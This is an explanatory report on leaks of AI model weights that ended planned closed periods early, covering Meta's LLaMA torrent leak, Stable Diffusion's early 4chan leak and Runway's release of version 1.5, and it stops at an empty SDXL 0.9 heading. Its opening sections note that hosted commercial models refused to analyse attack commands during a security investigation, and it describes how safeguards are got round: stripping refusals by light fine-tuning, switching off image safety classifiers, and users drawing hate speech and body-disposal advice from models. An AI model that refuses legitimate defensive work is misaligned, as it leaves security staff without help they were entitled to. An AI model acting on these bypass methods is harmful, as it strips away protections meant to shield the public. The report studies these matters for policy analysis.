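# Model weight leaks that ended planned closed periods early

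## What a closed period before open release is, and how it can end early

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer's computers adjust these billions of values during training, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that they represent what the model knows. Anyone who has the file and hardware with enough memory to load it can run and alter the model without asking anyone.

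Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. This is called closed deployment, and it is how the US company Anthropic offers its Claude models. Other developers publish the weights so that anyone can download them, which is called an open-weight release. An open-weight release is narrower than an "open source" one, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and the code that produced them (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

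A gated download is a middle option, where the developer gives copies only to applicants it approves. Stability AI offered its image generator SDXL 0.9 this way in June 2023. Researchers applied through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with an academic email address, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. In terms of control, a gated download is much closer to open release than to a closed period, because every approved applicant becomes a holder, meaning a person or organisation with a working copy, and the developer then depends on all of them not to share it.

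A closed period is the time when a developer intends to keep a model's weights from the public. A leak happens when the weights reach people the developer did not authorise, whether through sharing, a mistake or theft.

Leaks matter so much because nobody can recall a published copy. The developer can take down its own download page, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies, since people rehost the file elsewhere or keep it on their own disks. A developer can release a private model later, but it can't make a public one private again, whether the developer or a thief put the file online.

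Most of the developer's safeguards stop working too. In a closed deployment, the company can screen requests, look for abuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did when it found people using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. It can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's machine. The model's trained refusals remain, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can often remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a hobbyist term for models whose refusals have been removed.

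### The case for waiting

One purpose of a closed period is to gather information. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a paper on sexual deepfakes made with AI video generators, recommends a stage of limited access in which developers watch what real users do, spot patterns of misuse and fix the model before they publish it. A fix issued after release reaches only users who choose to install it.

A closed period also gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can run the model without restriction. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner based a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast, so a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a gaming chip a couple of years later. Trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading forever will therefore fail, and will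 become more invasive as it fails. She asks governments and companies to treat the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to warn the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software, expand disease monitoring, and stockpile protective equipment. She explicitly supports keeping frontier models private and releasing open equivalents months or years later.

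Toner's buffer, though, applies to the whole field rather than to one company's release schedule, so a leak ends it only if the leaked model can do something that no downloadable model could already do.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, the US laboratory led by Mira Murati, proposes releasing a model in stages. A limited group first gets access through an interface, then everyone gets monitored access, and finally the company may release the weights. Defenders get access first so that they can patch their systems, much as a researcher privately warns a software vendor before publicising a flaw. Vetted defenders can also fine-tune the model, and vetted safety researchers can study its internals. Those researchers need copies of the model unless they work on the company's machines. The company says that the stages do not automatically end in an open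 release, and it does not specify what evidence should justify each step.

Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, tie the delay to measured risk. They sort models into a green zone, where models can be released immediately, a yellow zone, where release should be restricted or staged, with gated download as one option, and a red zone, where models are withheld. Their example is Z.ai's own GLM-5.3, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct.

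None of these proposals specifies how long a closed period should last. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical comparison of release policies, Commey (2026) argues that the chosen defenders must get their protection working before the scheduled release and before a capable adversary obtains something equivalent by another route. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year closed period gives defenders about an 11% chance of a real head start, and a period that never ended would barely raise that chance, to one in nine. Commey chose those speeds as an illustration and did not measure them, but the example shows that a longer delay is not automatically better.

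There are serious objections to any closed period. Commey's own main objection is that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency may steal weights or buy access through intermediaries while a small organisation's security staff wait. Something like this happened in July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion. Commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attack commands, so its team finished the job on a downloaded model, GLM-5.2. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the further concern that society at large can't react to systems that only a company's staff have seen, though it concedes that delay probably helps against misuse in the near term. Its objection is to withholding access, so much of it doesn't apply to a developer that opens a service to everybody and holds back only the weights.

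The value of a closed period also depends on whether defenders can use the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that a capable model might let attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years at best. If he is right, a closed period of a few weeks could help considerably with patching software but hardly at all with developing vaccines.

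### Three different intentions

Accounts of leaks tend to lump together developers who wanted quite different things.

Some developers never planned to release their models openly. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not intend to release the model to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. It gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could get ahead of the model's hacking abilities. This purpose sounds like Toner's, but the restriction had no end date. Meta's LLaMA, which went to approved researchers in 2023 with no open release announced, is another example of an open-ended restriction. A leak from such a restriction can show how long the weights stayed private, but not what fraction of a planned closed period had passed, because no end was planned.

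Others announce a delay with an end. Stability AI said that SDXL 0.9 would be available for research only "during a limited period" while it collected feedback, with the open release of version 1.0 targeted for mid-July. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported, promised the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation. In the meantime selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, whom eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release of weights by safety before. (His employer wrote the zone framework together with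 Z.ai.)

The remaining group has already decided to publish and is getting ready. OpenAI was in this position in the summer of 2025, when it postponed its open-weight model again. ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again* quotes the project's head, Aidan Clark, saying that the team needed more time to release a model it could be proud of. If a file leaks in the last days before such a launch, the developer loses the surprise and perhaps some final testing. The leak is embarrassing, but it provides very little evidence about whether weights would stay private for six months.

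Only cases with an announced delay directly test whether a developer can hold weights for a chosen time and then release them. The other two kinds of case are useful for showing how weights leak, but a success rate that counted all three together would be meaningless.

It is not always clear what counts as a closed period. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in mid-July that the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, would follow "after testing", with no date. By the end of the month, Thinking Machines counted it among its released open-weight models. This was a delay before an announced release, but without a date, nobody could have said how much of the delay a leak had cut off.

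### How the period ends early

There are five main routes:

- A holder shares its copy. An approved researcher, a customer or a testing partner passes the file to a friend or posts it. Commey's calculation explicitly leaves this route out, so its odds are too kind to any plan that hands copies to many people.
- Somebody uploads the file by mistake, for instance by making a download page public before launch day.
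- An intruder breaks in and takes it, from the developer or from any holder with weaker security.
- A co-owner publishes it. Organisations sometimes build a model together, and one of them may believe it has every right to release. Whether this is a leak depends on whose intention counts.
- A rival releases an equal model. No file escapes, but the head start is over all the same.

Competitors can end a developer's head start before it releases its weights, a risk that usually gets too little attention. Commey reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's previous estimate was six to ten months. A frontier developer that plans to hold its weights for a year can therefore expect competitors to catch up before then, even with perfect security.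 Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can shorten the head start further because it copies much of the ability without access to the weights.

Planners can combine the risks of sharing, mistakes and theft into a single leak rate, the chance per unit of time that weights still private will leak. They need a separate estimate for a rival's release, because securing the weights better does not prevent it.

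### Measuring what was lost

Three numbers make the cases comparable. The planned length is the time from the first outside access to the weights to the announced date of open release. Days held counts from the same start to the leak, or to the open release if nothing leaked first. The share of the period lost is the number of planned days remaining at the leak divided by the planned length.

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives copies of the weights to researchers on 1 June and promises an open release on 1 July. On 13 June, somebody posts the weights publicly. The closed period was meant to last 30 days but lasted 12, which is 18 days (60%) shorter than planned.

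A closed period should be counted from the day copies go out. If the developer had announced the plan on 1 May and we counted from then, the planned period would be 61 days, the weights would have stayed private for 43 of them, and the share lost would drop to about 30%. The same leak would look half as bad, even though no outsider had a copy in May and those 31 days therefore don't show whether holders can keep a file private. Counting from the announcement can also make the period too short, because some outsiders get access before the public hears anything. Thinking Machines, for example, gave four organisations early access to its main Inkling model for testing before release.

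If a developer shares no copies of the weights, the closed period starts when outsiders first get access to the model itself. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened a hosted service for its Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, so the closed period lasted eleven days. Preventing a leak for eleven days is much easier when outsiders can only use a hosted service than when several hundred researchers have copies, so the number of days can mislead unless the report also notes who held copies.

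A developer can also end its own closed period early. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's weights came out three days early. Z.ai published them itself, so those days count as a change of plan, not a loss to a leak.

The share lost is also calculated as if everyone got the model when it leaked, which overstates early access to the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3. Most people who download a model that large can't do much with it until somebody makes a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower precision to make the file smaller and easier to run. Even that copy may be too big for them.

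Commey wants release records to note four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when particular groups could actually use them. Studying leaks also requires the date when someone outside the developer first received a copy.

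## How Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later, anybody could get them through a link on 4chan, a mostly anonymous message board. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

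The four models, 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B, are named for their approximate number of weights in billions. Meta's paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13B model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being ten times smaller, and that it could run on a single GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI work. Meta wanted small models so that research groups without large computing clusters could study them. Their small size also made an unauthorised copy far more useful than a copy of a giant model would have been.

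### What Meta intended

Meta licensed LLaMA only for noncommercial research, although *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) used the words "publicly releasing". It said it would approve people from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories "on a case-by-case basis", partly to prevent misuse. It announced no date for releasing the weights to anyone else. Applicants filled in a Google form, and approved ones received an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises the download, according to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository.

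Meta didn't offer the public a hosted version of LLaMA, and Fortune (2023) reported on launch day that the company was not using the model in its own products. The release was therefore a gated download rather than a closed deployment, and outsiders could officially use the model only by getting a complete copy.

The New York Times (2023) reported that December that the arrangement followed an argument inside the company. Meta's researchers in Paris had built the model under the name Genesis and wanted to publish it as open source. The legal and policy teams objected that this might give powerful technology to people with bad intentions, and that Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that open release could attract regulators who were already watching the company. Zuckerberg, who wanted to release something quickly after ChatGPT's success,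 had the model renamed and sent to outside researchers. The gated download looks like a compromise between the two camps, though the newspaper doesn't call it one.

Meta distributed the files itself, so the LLaMA leak is evidence about whether a large group of outsiders will keep a file private, not about how well a company can guard weights on its own servers. The restriction also had no planned end date, so the share of the closed period lost can't be calculated, unlike for Meta's later Llama 3.1 405B, which leaked days before its planned launch.

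### How the weights got out

The 4chan post contained a torrent, a small file or link that lets people download files from one another. BitTorrent software splits a large file into pieces, and everyone who downloads pieces also passes them on. The download has no central server to switch off, and it gets more robust as more people join.

The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date the post to Friday, 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) instead dates it to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March, and attributes it to a user called "llamanon". Counting from the announcement, the weights stayed private for seven days at most, or six on Tech Newsday's date. The count would probably be slightly lower if it started when the first approved researcher received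 a link, but Meta has not published that date.

The torrent probably contained all four sizes of LLaMA, although Tech Newsday also names only the 7B and 65B models. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who publishes on GitHub as shawwn, downloaded the whole set and listed 7B, 13B, 30B and 65B (the "30B" folder is the model that Meta calls 33B). Together they came to 219 GiB, or about 235 billion bytes.

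Two people checked that the files were real. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and found that they matched. Presser verified the files by accident. The torrent was going to take him more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's own server. According to a transcript of his interview with The Verge, Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had evidently left it in the bundle by mistake. Presser downloaded the weights from Meta in about half an hour and then loaded them into a torrent program, which immediately began sharing them. Torrent software compares each piece with a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, before sharing it, so the files from Meta's server had to be identical to those in the torrent.

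Presser then publicized the link on Twitter. Meta shut it off within about two hours, at around 2 a.m. his time, while he was at a party with friends. He went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying the files to a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for outgoing traffic. The host of a file this large normally pays for every download, and Presser reckoned that a popular model could run up thousands of dollars, but free traffic allowed one hobbyist to supply the public. He assumed that thousands of people had used his copy.

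The only technical measure Meta could take on its own gave it an hour and a half, during which the torrent was still running.

CyberScoop reported that someone also opened a pull request in Meta's own code repository, asking the company to add a torrent link to the leaked weights. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's files. Almost anyone can open one on a public repository, but the change takes effect only if the owners accept it. The request put the leak in front of people who were looking for the official download.

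### Why it happened so quickly

The New York Times reported that 4,000 outside researchers received LLaMA, but did not specify how many had their links by 3 March. No other source gives a figure for approvals. Meta later counted more than 100,000 requests for access over several months, not all of which were necessarily approved. Fewer people may have had the weights in the first week, but one leaker was enough. Even if Meta's screening had picked trustworthy people 99.9% of the time, it would have let through about four potential leakers among 4,000 recipients.

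Accounts differ on how strict the screening was. Presser described the recipients as hand-picked. According to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in May 2023, people gave Meta an email address and downloaded the files once the company had vetted them. Two US senators later said the vetting appeared minimal. Meta did not publish its criteria, so outsiders couldn't tell how many applications it had refused or why. But checking applicants' employers and research interests wouldn't have revealed who might leak the weights anyway, since a genuine researcher may believe that models should be public.

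Meta could not control a copy once someone had downloaded it, and unlike ChatGPT, the raw model had not been trained to refuse certain requests.

Meta may have been able to identify the leaker. It had sent each approved applicant an individual link, and the torrent included the leaker's link. Presser thought the company could match that link to its records. Some people had speculated that a Meta employee was responsible, but he thought an approved applicant was more likely. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from, and nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

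The individual links were still a poor deterrent, because anyone who deleted the link before sharing the folder would have removed the clue. If Di Ferrante's match was exact, the weights themselves had no hidden mark that differed between recipients, and a more careful leaker would have been hard to distinguish from the other holders.

### What people did with the weights

Presser recalled that early users posted terrible output on Twitter and concluded that the model didn't work. He traced the problem to the settings in Meta's sample code that control how the model picks each next word. For example, the code did nothing to discourage repetition, so the model would go on about the same thing. By 7 March he had published better settings, and he judged the results close to GPT-3's.

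Hardware was the other obstacle. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own the equipment to run the largest LLaMA model. That was true, but quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, soon let people run the smaller models on their own computers. The full download held 118 billion weights in about 235 billion bytes, or two bytes (16 bits) per weight. At that precision the 7B model needs about 14 GB of memory and the 65B model about 130 GB. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves those numbers, and by 5 March a commenter whom Presser quoted was running the 65B model on one 80 GB data-centre card that cost $1.50 an hour to rent. At 4 bits the 7B model needs about 3.5 GB, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory.

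On 11 March the programmer Simon Willison got the 7B model working on his MacBook Pro with llama.cpp, a program by Georgi Gerganov. Willison (2023) reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that the model file was just 4 GB, and that Artem Andreenko had LLaMA running the following day on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a bank card. This was nine days after the torrent, so any defender who had counted on LLaMA's hardware needs for protection would have had little more than a week.

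Stanford University researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. VentureBeat reported that Meta had approved Stanford's access, so Alpaca would presumably have existed without the 4chan leak, although accounts of the leak often include it among the consequences. Stanford put a demonstration online and then took it down. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, said the team had become increasingly concerned about misuse outside research. The team also held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

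Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, where users had uploaded the weights. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, published a notice in which GitHub's staff told a user that Meta considered his copy an unauthorised distribution and a copyright infringement. The user's GitHub page went offline. Delangue also warned people against uploading the weights.

These requests worked on companies with a legal department and a reason to cooperate, but they didn't remove the torrents or the copies on people's own disks. A month later, Hugging Face itself still hosted a copy. *LLaMA-7B-HF*, uploaded by Neko-Institute-of-Science, offered the 7B model in a converted format and linked to a torrent of all the sizes, with a label that appears to date it to 4 April. The takedowns may have made the weights harder to find for people who were only mildly curious. Chris Meserole of the Brookings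 Institution thought this was the worst possible outcome, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public while every malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

Meta's public position hardly changed. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, reported on 8 March that the company also said it would continue its open research.

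On 18 July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared, Meta released Llama 2 openly and allowed commercial use. Meta (2023) argued in the announcement that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and fix problems together. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests within a week of the release.

The Paris researchers had wanted an open release before the leak, and LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had been pressing the business case to Zuckerberg since late 2022 or the start of 2023. The leak did weaken the case for keeping a successor private, since the feared exposure had already happened, but the timing of Llama 2's release doesn't show that the leak forced it. Llama 2 was also a new model, so its release doesn't make the 2023 restriction on the original weights a planned delay.

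### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, about three months after the leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg as leaders of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread widely. They also complained that the company had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment before releasing it and that its paper contained little about preventing abuse. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) reproduces the letter in full.

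They also compared the model's behaviour with ChatGPT's. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. This is a fair description of the risk, but it has more to do with Meta's choice to share a raw model than with the leak, since an approved researcher would have got the same note.

The senators accepted that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses when they have a full model, and that leaving AI to a few companies could stifle competition. But they objected that a developer can no longer respond to abuse once people have downloaded the model.

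They wanted answers by 15 June. Their questions included how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop those researchers from spreading the weights, and whether it had considered giving them access through an interface or a sandbox on Meta's machines. The last question is the most useful for anyone planning a closed period. A sandbox would have let researchers run and inspect the model without downloading it, so anyone leaking the weights would first have had to get them out of Meta's systems. It would also have cost Meta more and given researchers less freedom to alter the model.

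Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the senators' letter. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he reaffirmed a "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research" at a company meeting that week. About a week after the letter, there were reports that Meta was preparing a commercially usable successor. Meta then released Llama 2 with a guide to responsible use, a list of prohibited uses and an account of adversarial testing, which covered some of what the senators had found missing. Meta didn't present any of this as a response to the senators.

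Meta probably did not want the weights to spread, although the senators hinted in their letter that it might have been happy to lose control of them. They noted that Meta called the event a leak while LeCun was saying that open models were key to the company's success. LeCun did tell The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". But Meta closed the leaker's link in the middle of the night and sent copyright notices to the sites hosting the weights. It seems more likely that Meta had accepted a high risk of a leak because a leak would do it little harm.

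### The predicted harm and the recorded harm

After the leak was reported, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody knew everything these models could do, each widely distributed model was another chance for someone to find a dangerous ability. The senators also raised concerns about fraud, malware, harassment and privacy violations.

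The concrete cases from the following months were much smaller. The senators reported that people had used LLaMA to create profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, built a chatbot on the 13B model, and its users got it to produce hate speech. Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, got Stanford's system to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught and to write comments supporting Hitler's views. In a private chat, he compared making such a system public to leaving a grenade for everyone in a grocery store.

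Not all of these examples resulted from the leak. Stanford had approved access, and Ortega told DeepLearning.AI that he had also downloaded the weights legitimately. The senators did not specify whether the Tinder users had a leaked copy. At least two of the three examples could therefore have happened under Meta's original plan, and it isn't clear that the third required the torrent.

Several people had expected the alarm to prove largely unfounded. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied that others had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there were no documented cases. Their answer depended partly on how they defined malicious use. They excluded students cheating and websites filling up with AI spam, on the grounds that the people responsible didn't intend to cause harm, though most people who worry about spam would count it.

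Vipul Ved Prakash, who runs the AI company Together and previously helped build a widely deployed spam filter, told VentureBeat that spammers had far cheaper ways to write messages. His argument is convincing for bulk spam, where one text goes to a million people, but less so for the personalised messages that Ladish had in mind, because a language model makes it cheap to write a separate letter to each victim. LeCun thought that the bottleneck was distribution, and that social networks could stop toxic material from spreading no matter who had written it. Such moderation helps with public propaganda but does little about a fraudulent email or instructions that somebody reads at home.

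By the end of 2023, Meta's executives were saying they had seen no major drawbacks to sharing models. Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology* (2023), which summarises a Bloomberg report, quotes LeCun as seeing "no commercial downside". This claim is about Meta's business and comes from the company that decided to share the models, and it doesn't settle whether anyone else was hurt.

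The predicted wave of spam and fraud did not visibly arrive, so the evidence favours the sceptics about LLaMA. That evidence is weak, though, because Meta has no log of what people do with a model at home, and a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. Criminals could also use ChatGPT, as the senators pointed out, so any extra contribution from LLaMA would have been hard to detect. The evidence also covers only a model of roughly GPT-3's ability. Presser, who did more than almost anyone to spread the weights, accepted that distributing models this way could become dangerous within ten years, but he thought LLaMA wasn't dangerous yet.

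Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, argued instead that the release hardly mattered. By June 2023 a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had published Falcon, a 40B model that he considered better. If he was right, keeping LLaMA secure would have preserved a head start of only about three months. The comparison is imperfect, because the excitement over LLaMA may have encouraged others to publish. The LLaMA paper had also described the training data in enough detail for Prakash's company to start recreating the dataset, so rivals could have learned a good deal without the weights.

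### Whether the leak helped research

The case for the leak rests on work by people whom Meta's form would have excluded or delayed. Presser, who had no approved access, found the faulty settings within days. Hobbyists showed that useful language models could run on cheap hardware, and Willison thought that, given the licence, proving this would be LLaMA's main legacy. Di Ferrante considered open systems a net good because they prevent a few companies from being the only ones able to serve complex models. In a memo that became public in May 2023, a Google engineer warned that Google and OpenAI could lose their lead to open software like LLaMA.

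Much of this work could have been done without the leak. An approved researcher could have corrected the settings or written a quantising program, and people with authorised copies were also doing ambitious work, such as Alpaca. The torrent sped things up by letting thousands of people try the model at once without waiting for approval. This helped, but nobody can say how much later Meta's 4,000 researchers would have produced the same results.

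The leak's benefits were also badly distributed. DeepLearning.AI, which favoured wide release, pointed out the irony that bad actors would use the leaked copy freely while conscientious researchers obeyed the licence and did without. A university group still waiting for approval on 3 March could use the torrent only by breaking Meta's terms.

Biderman worried that if people do not respect a company's good-faith attempt to share a model with academics, the next company will find it harder to share anything. Meta instead opened its next model to nearly everyone. But it already had strong commercial reasons to be open, so its reaction is a poor guide to what a developer would do if it regarded a leak as a disaster.

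## Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, leaked before their open release

Stability AI's image generators Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 leaked from its research programmes in August 2022 and July 2023. Unlike Meta with LLaMA, the company had promised to open both models. Each time, it gave copies to researchers and planned to publish the weights a few weeks later. It also lost control of the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, when a partner that had helped build the model published it.

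These are all text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, and they are small enough to run on home computers. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 GB of memory on an ordinary graphics card. Six days after the public release, Willison pointed Mac owners to instructions for running it on Apple's M1 chips. Anyone with a suitable computer could therefore use a leaked copy almost at once, without waiting for a quantised version.

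### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI invited researchers to apply for the weights, which Hugging Face hosted, and promised a public release "soon" without giving a date. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day with the model, but only the approved researchers received files they could pass on.

The announcement is undated, but two other articles put the release of the first copies to researchers between about 8 and 12 August. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion A Model To Rival DALL E 2 With Fewer Restrictions*, from 12 August, told readers they could download the weights once they had access. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*, from 18 August, reported that just over a thousand researchers had received the model the week before.

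The earliest dated evidence of a leak is *Incident 314*, an entry dated 17 August in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. According to the entry, Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its release date, and users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. ActuIA also reported that the model leaked early and that 4chan users generated nude images with it, but the two accounts may not be independent. The database entry links to a single news report and doesn't identify who posted the file or explain how they got it.

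The entry is mainly about the deepfakes, and people needed the weights to make them. So the leak itself may have happened a few days before 17 August.

Stability published the weights on 22 August. If researchers got the first copies on 10 August, the middle of the possible range, the leak cut off the last five days of a twelve-day closed period, or 42%. The loss would be 36% if the period started on 8 August and 50% if it started on 12 August. An earlier leak would make the loss larger.

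These percentages are based on 22 August as the planned end, but Stability never announced that date in advance. On 18 August, ETCentric reported that the company still expected to release the model "in the coming weeks", and Stability released it four days later. It may have brought the release forward because the file was already out, in which case the leak shortened the closed period by more than five days. But its release announcement doesn't mention the leak, and a company that promises a release "soon" may well mean within a fortnight.

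### What Stability did with the time

Stability AI used the closed period to prepare for misuse as well as to finish the model. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two additions the company worked on with lawyers, ethicists and engineers at Hugging Face. One was a licence that allows commercial use but makes each user responsible for using the model ethically and legally. Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence, and anyone who offers the model as a service must show the licence to their users. The other was a safety classifier, a separate program that checks each finished picture and removes those the user may not want to see. Stability also drew on data from its beta tests.

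People using the leaked file before 22 August had neither of these, but the missing classifier probably made little difference to anyone who wanted to create pornography. The classifier was part of the software around the model, not the weights, and Stability said in its announcement that users could easily adjust its settings. ActuIA noted that they could also switch it off. A 4chan user who made a celebrity deepfake on 17 August could have made the same picture on 23 August by changing a little code.

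The leak therefore brought the abuse forward by days. It doesn't seem to have enabled anything that Stability's plan would have prevented. Most of the harm to the people in the pictures came from Stability's decision to publish a model that could produce such images. ETCentric had contrasted Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, whose filters blocked pictures of public figures. Users couldn't remove those filters because OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 as a closed deployment.

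The leaked file may also have been slightly behind the finished one. Stability had given researchers version 1.3 and recommended version 1.4 to the public, describing the difference as "a few extra training steps". The version labels, 440k and 470k, suggest about 7% more training. Stability also expected the released model to need only 6.9 GB of graphics memory. These improvements were useful, but anyone with the researchers' copy already had nearly everything in the public release.

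### Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by a partner

After August, Stability worked on a successor, version 1.5, but held it back. On 20 October 2022, 59 days after the first public release, Runway published the weights on Hugging Face anyway. Runway makes creative software and had helped develop Stable Diffusion from the start. The release involved no break-in, unlike the intrusion at the image-generation company NovelAI that same month.

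The page looked like an ordinary release. Hugging Face's change log (2022) shows that a member of its staff created the model's description on the day the model appeared. Stability then asked Hugging Face to take the model down.

julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion attached to the model's page, announced the request. He wrote on behalf of Hugging Face that Stability had characterised the publication as a leak of its intellectual property. The site didn't know what agreements, if any, existed between the two companies, so it marked the model as disputed while it waited for a formal legal request. It also asked both companies to explain themselves in the thread.

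Only Runway did so. Its chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied that version 1.5 continued research his company had created and published with academic partners. He named the developers as Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich, a German university, and pointed out that the model had an open licence. He wrote that there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model", presenting Stability as a donor of computer time rather than the model's owner.

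Stability's legal team soon withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Stability gave no explanation there. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum later reported that Runway had created version 1.5 and Stability had paid for the computing power. A Stability spokesperson emphasised that the company neither released nor maintained that version.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Stability's August announcement had credited Esser and Rombach with leading the project and said the model had trained on Stability's cluster of 4,000 specialised processors. The companies disagreed about whether paying for the training gave Stability the right to decide when the model came out. That would depend on a contract, which neither side produced in the thread. Stability's withdrawal made Runway's position look stronger, but Stability may also have concluded that a public fight with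 a partner would do more damage than the release. One participant in the discussion suggested a mixture of both, in which Stability realised it faced bad press and also cleared up its own confusion about the licence.

Another participant argued that nobody could steal version 1.5, because it built on earlier versions whose licence lets anyone distribute modified copies. But that licence protects a person who lawfully has a copy. It doesn't oblige a company to hand over a model it hasn't published, and a separate agreement between partners could still require them to wait. The argument would help Runway only if no such agreement existed.

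The account of Stability's reasons for waiting is also second-hand. People in the thread linked an article that they took to be the company's official position. They understood it to mean that Stability was under political pressure over sexual images, and that Anna Eshoo, a US congresswoman from California, had raised the model with national security officials. Some feared that Runway's decision would provoke a ban on open models. Others thought the delay was pointless, since version 1.4 was already public and people had quickly learned to turn off its filter.

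The second group had a good argument if Stability intended to publish the same weights a month or two later. Waiting would have protected hardly anyone, because a person who wanted to make deepfakes could use version 1.4 in the meantime. A delay would have made more sense if the company planned to change the model so that it could no longer produce such images. Even then, version 1.4 would have stayed in circulation, and users who disliked the change could have kept using it.

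Version 1.5 became one of the most popular downloadable image generators. IEEE Spectrum reported that Stanford researchers later found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a data set used to train several such models, including this one. By then Stability could only disown version 1.5, not withdraw it. But Stability had also trained its earlier model on a subset of LAION's huge collection of web images, so that model had a similar problem. The abuse images are therefore a reason to check training data before any release, but they don't show that Runway's timing caused the harm.

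The share of the closed period that Stability lost can't be calculated, because the users who complained that it had been promising version 1.5 for weeks gave no date. If Runway had equal rights to the model, its release wasn't a leak, and only Stability's plan failed. Either way, good security doesn't prevent a release by someone with legitimate access to the file.

### SDXL 0.9, summer 2023

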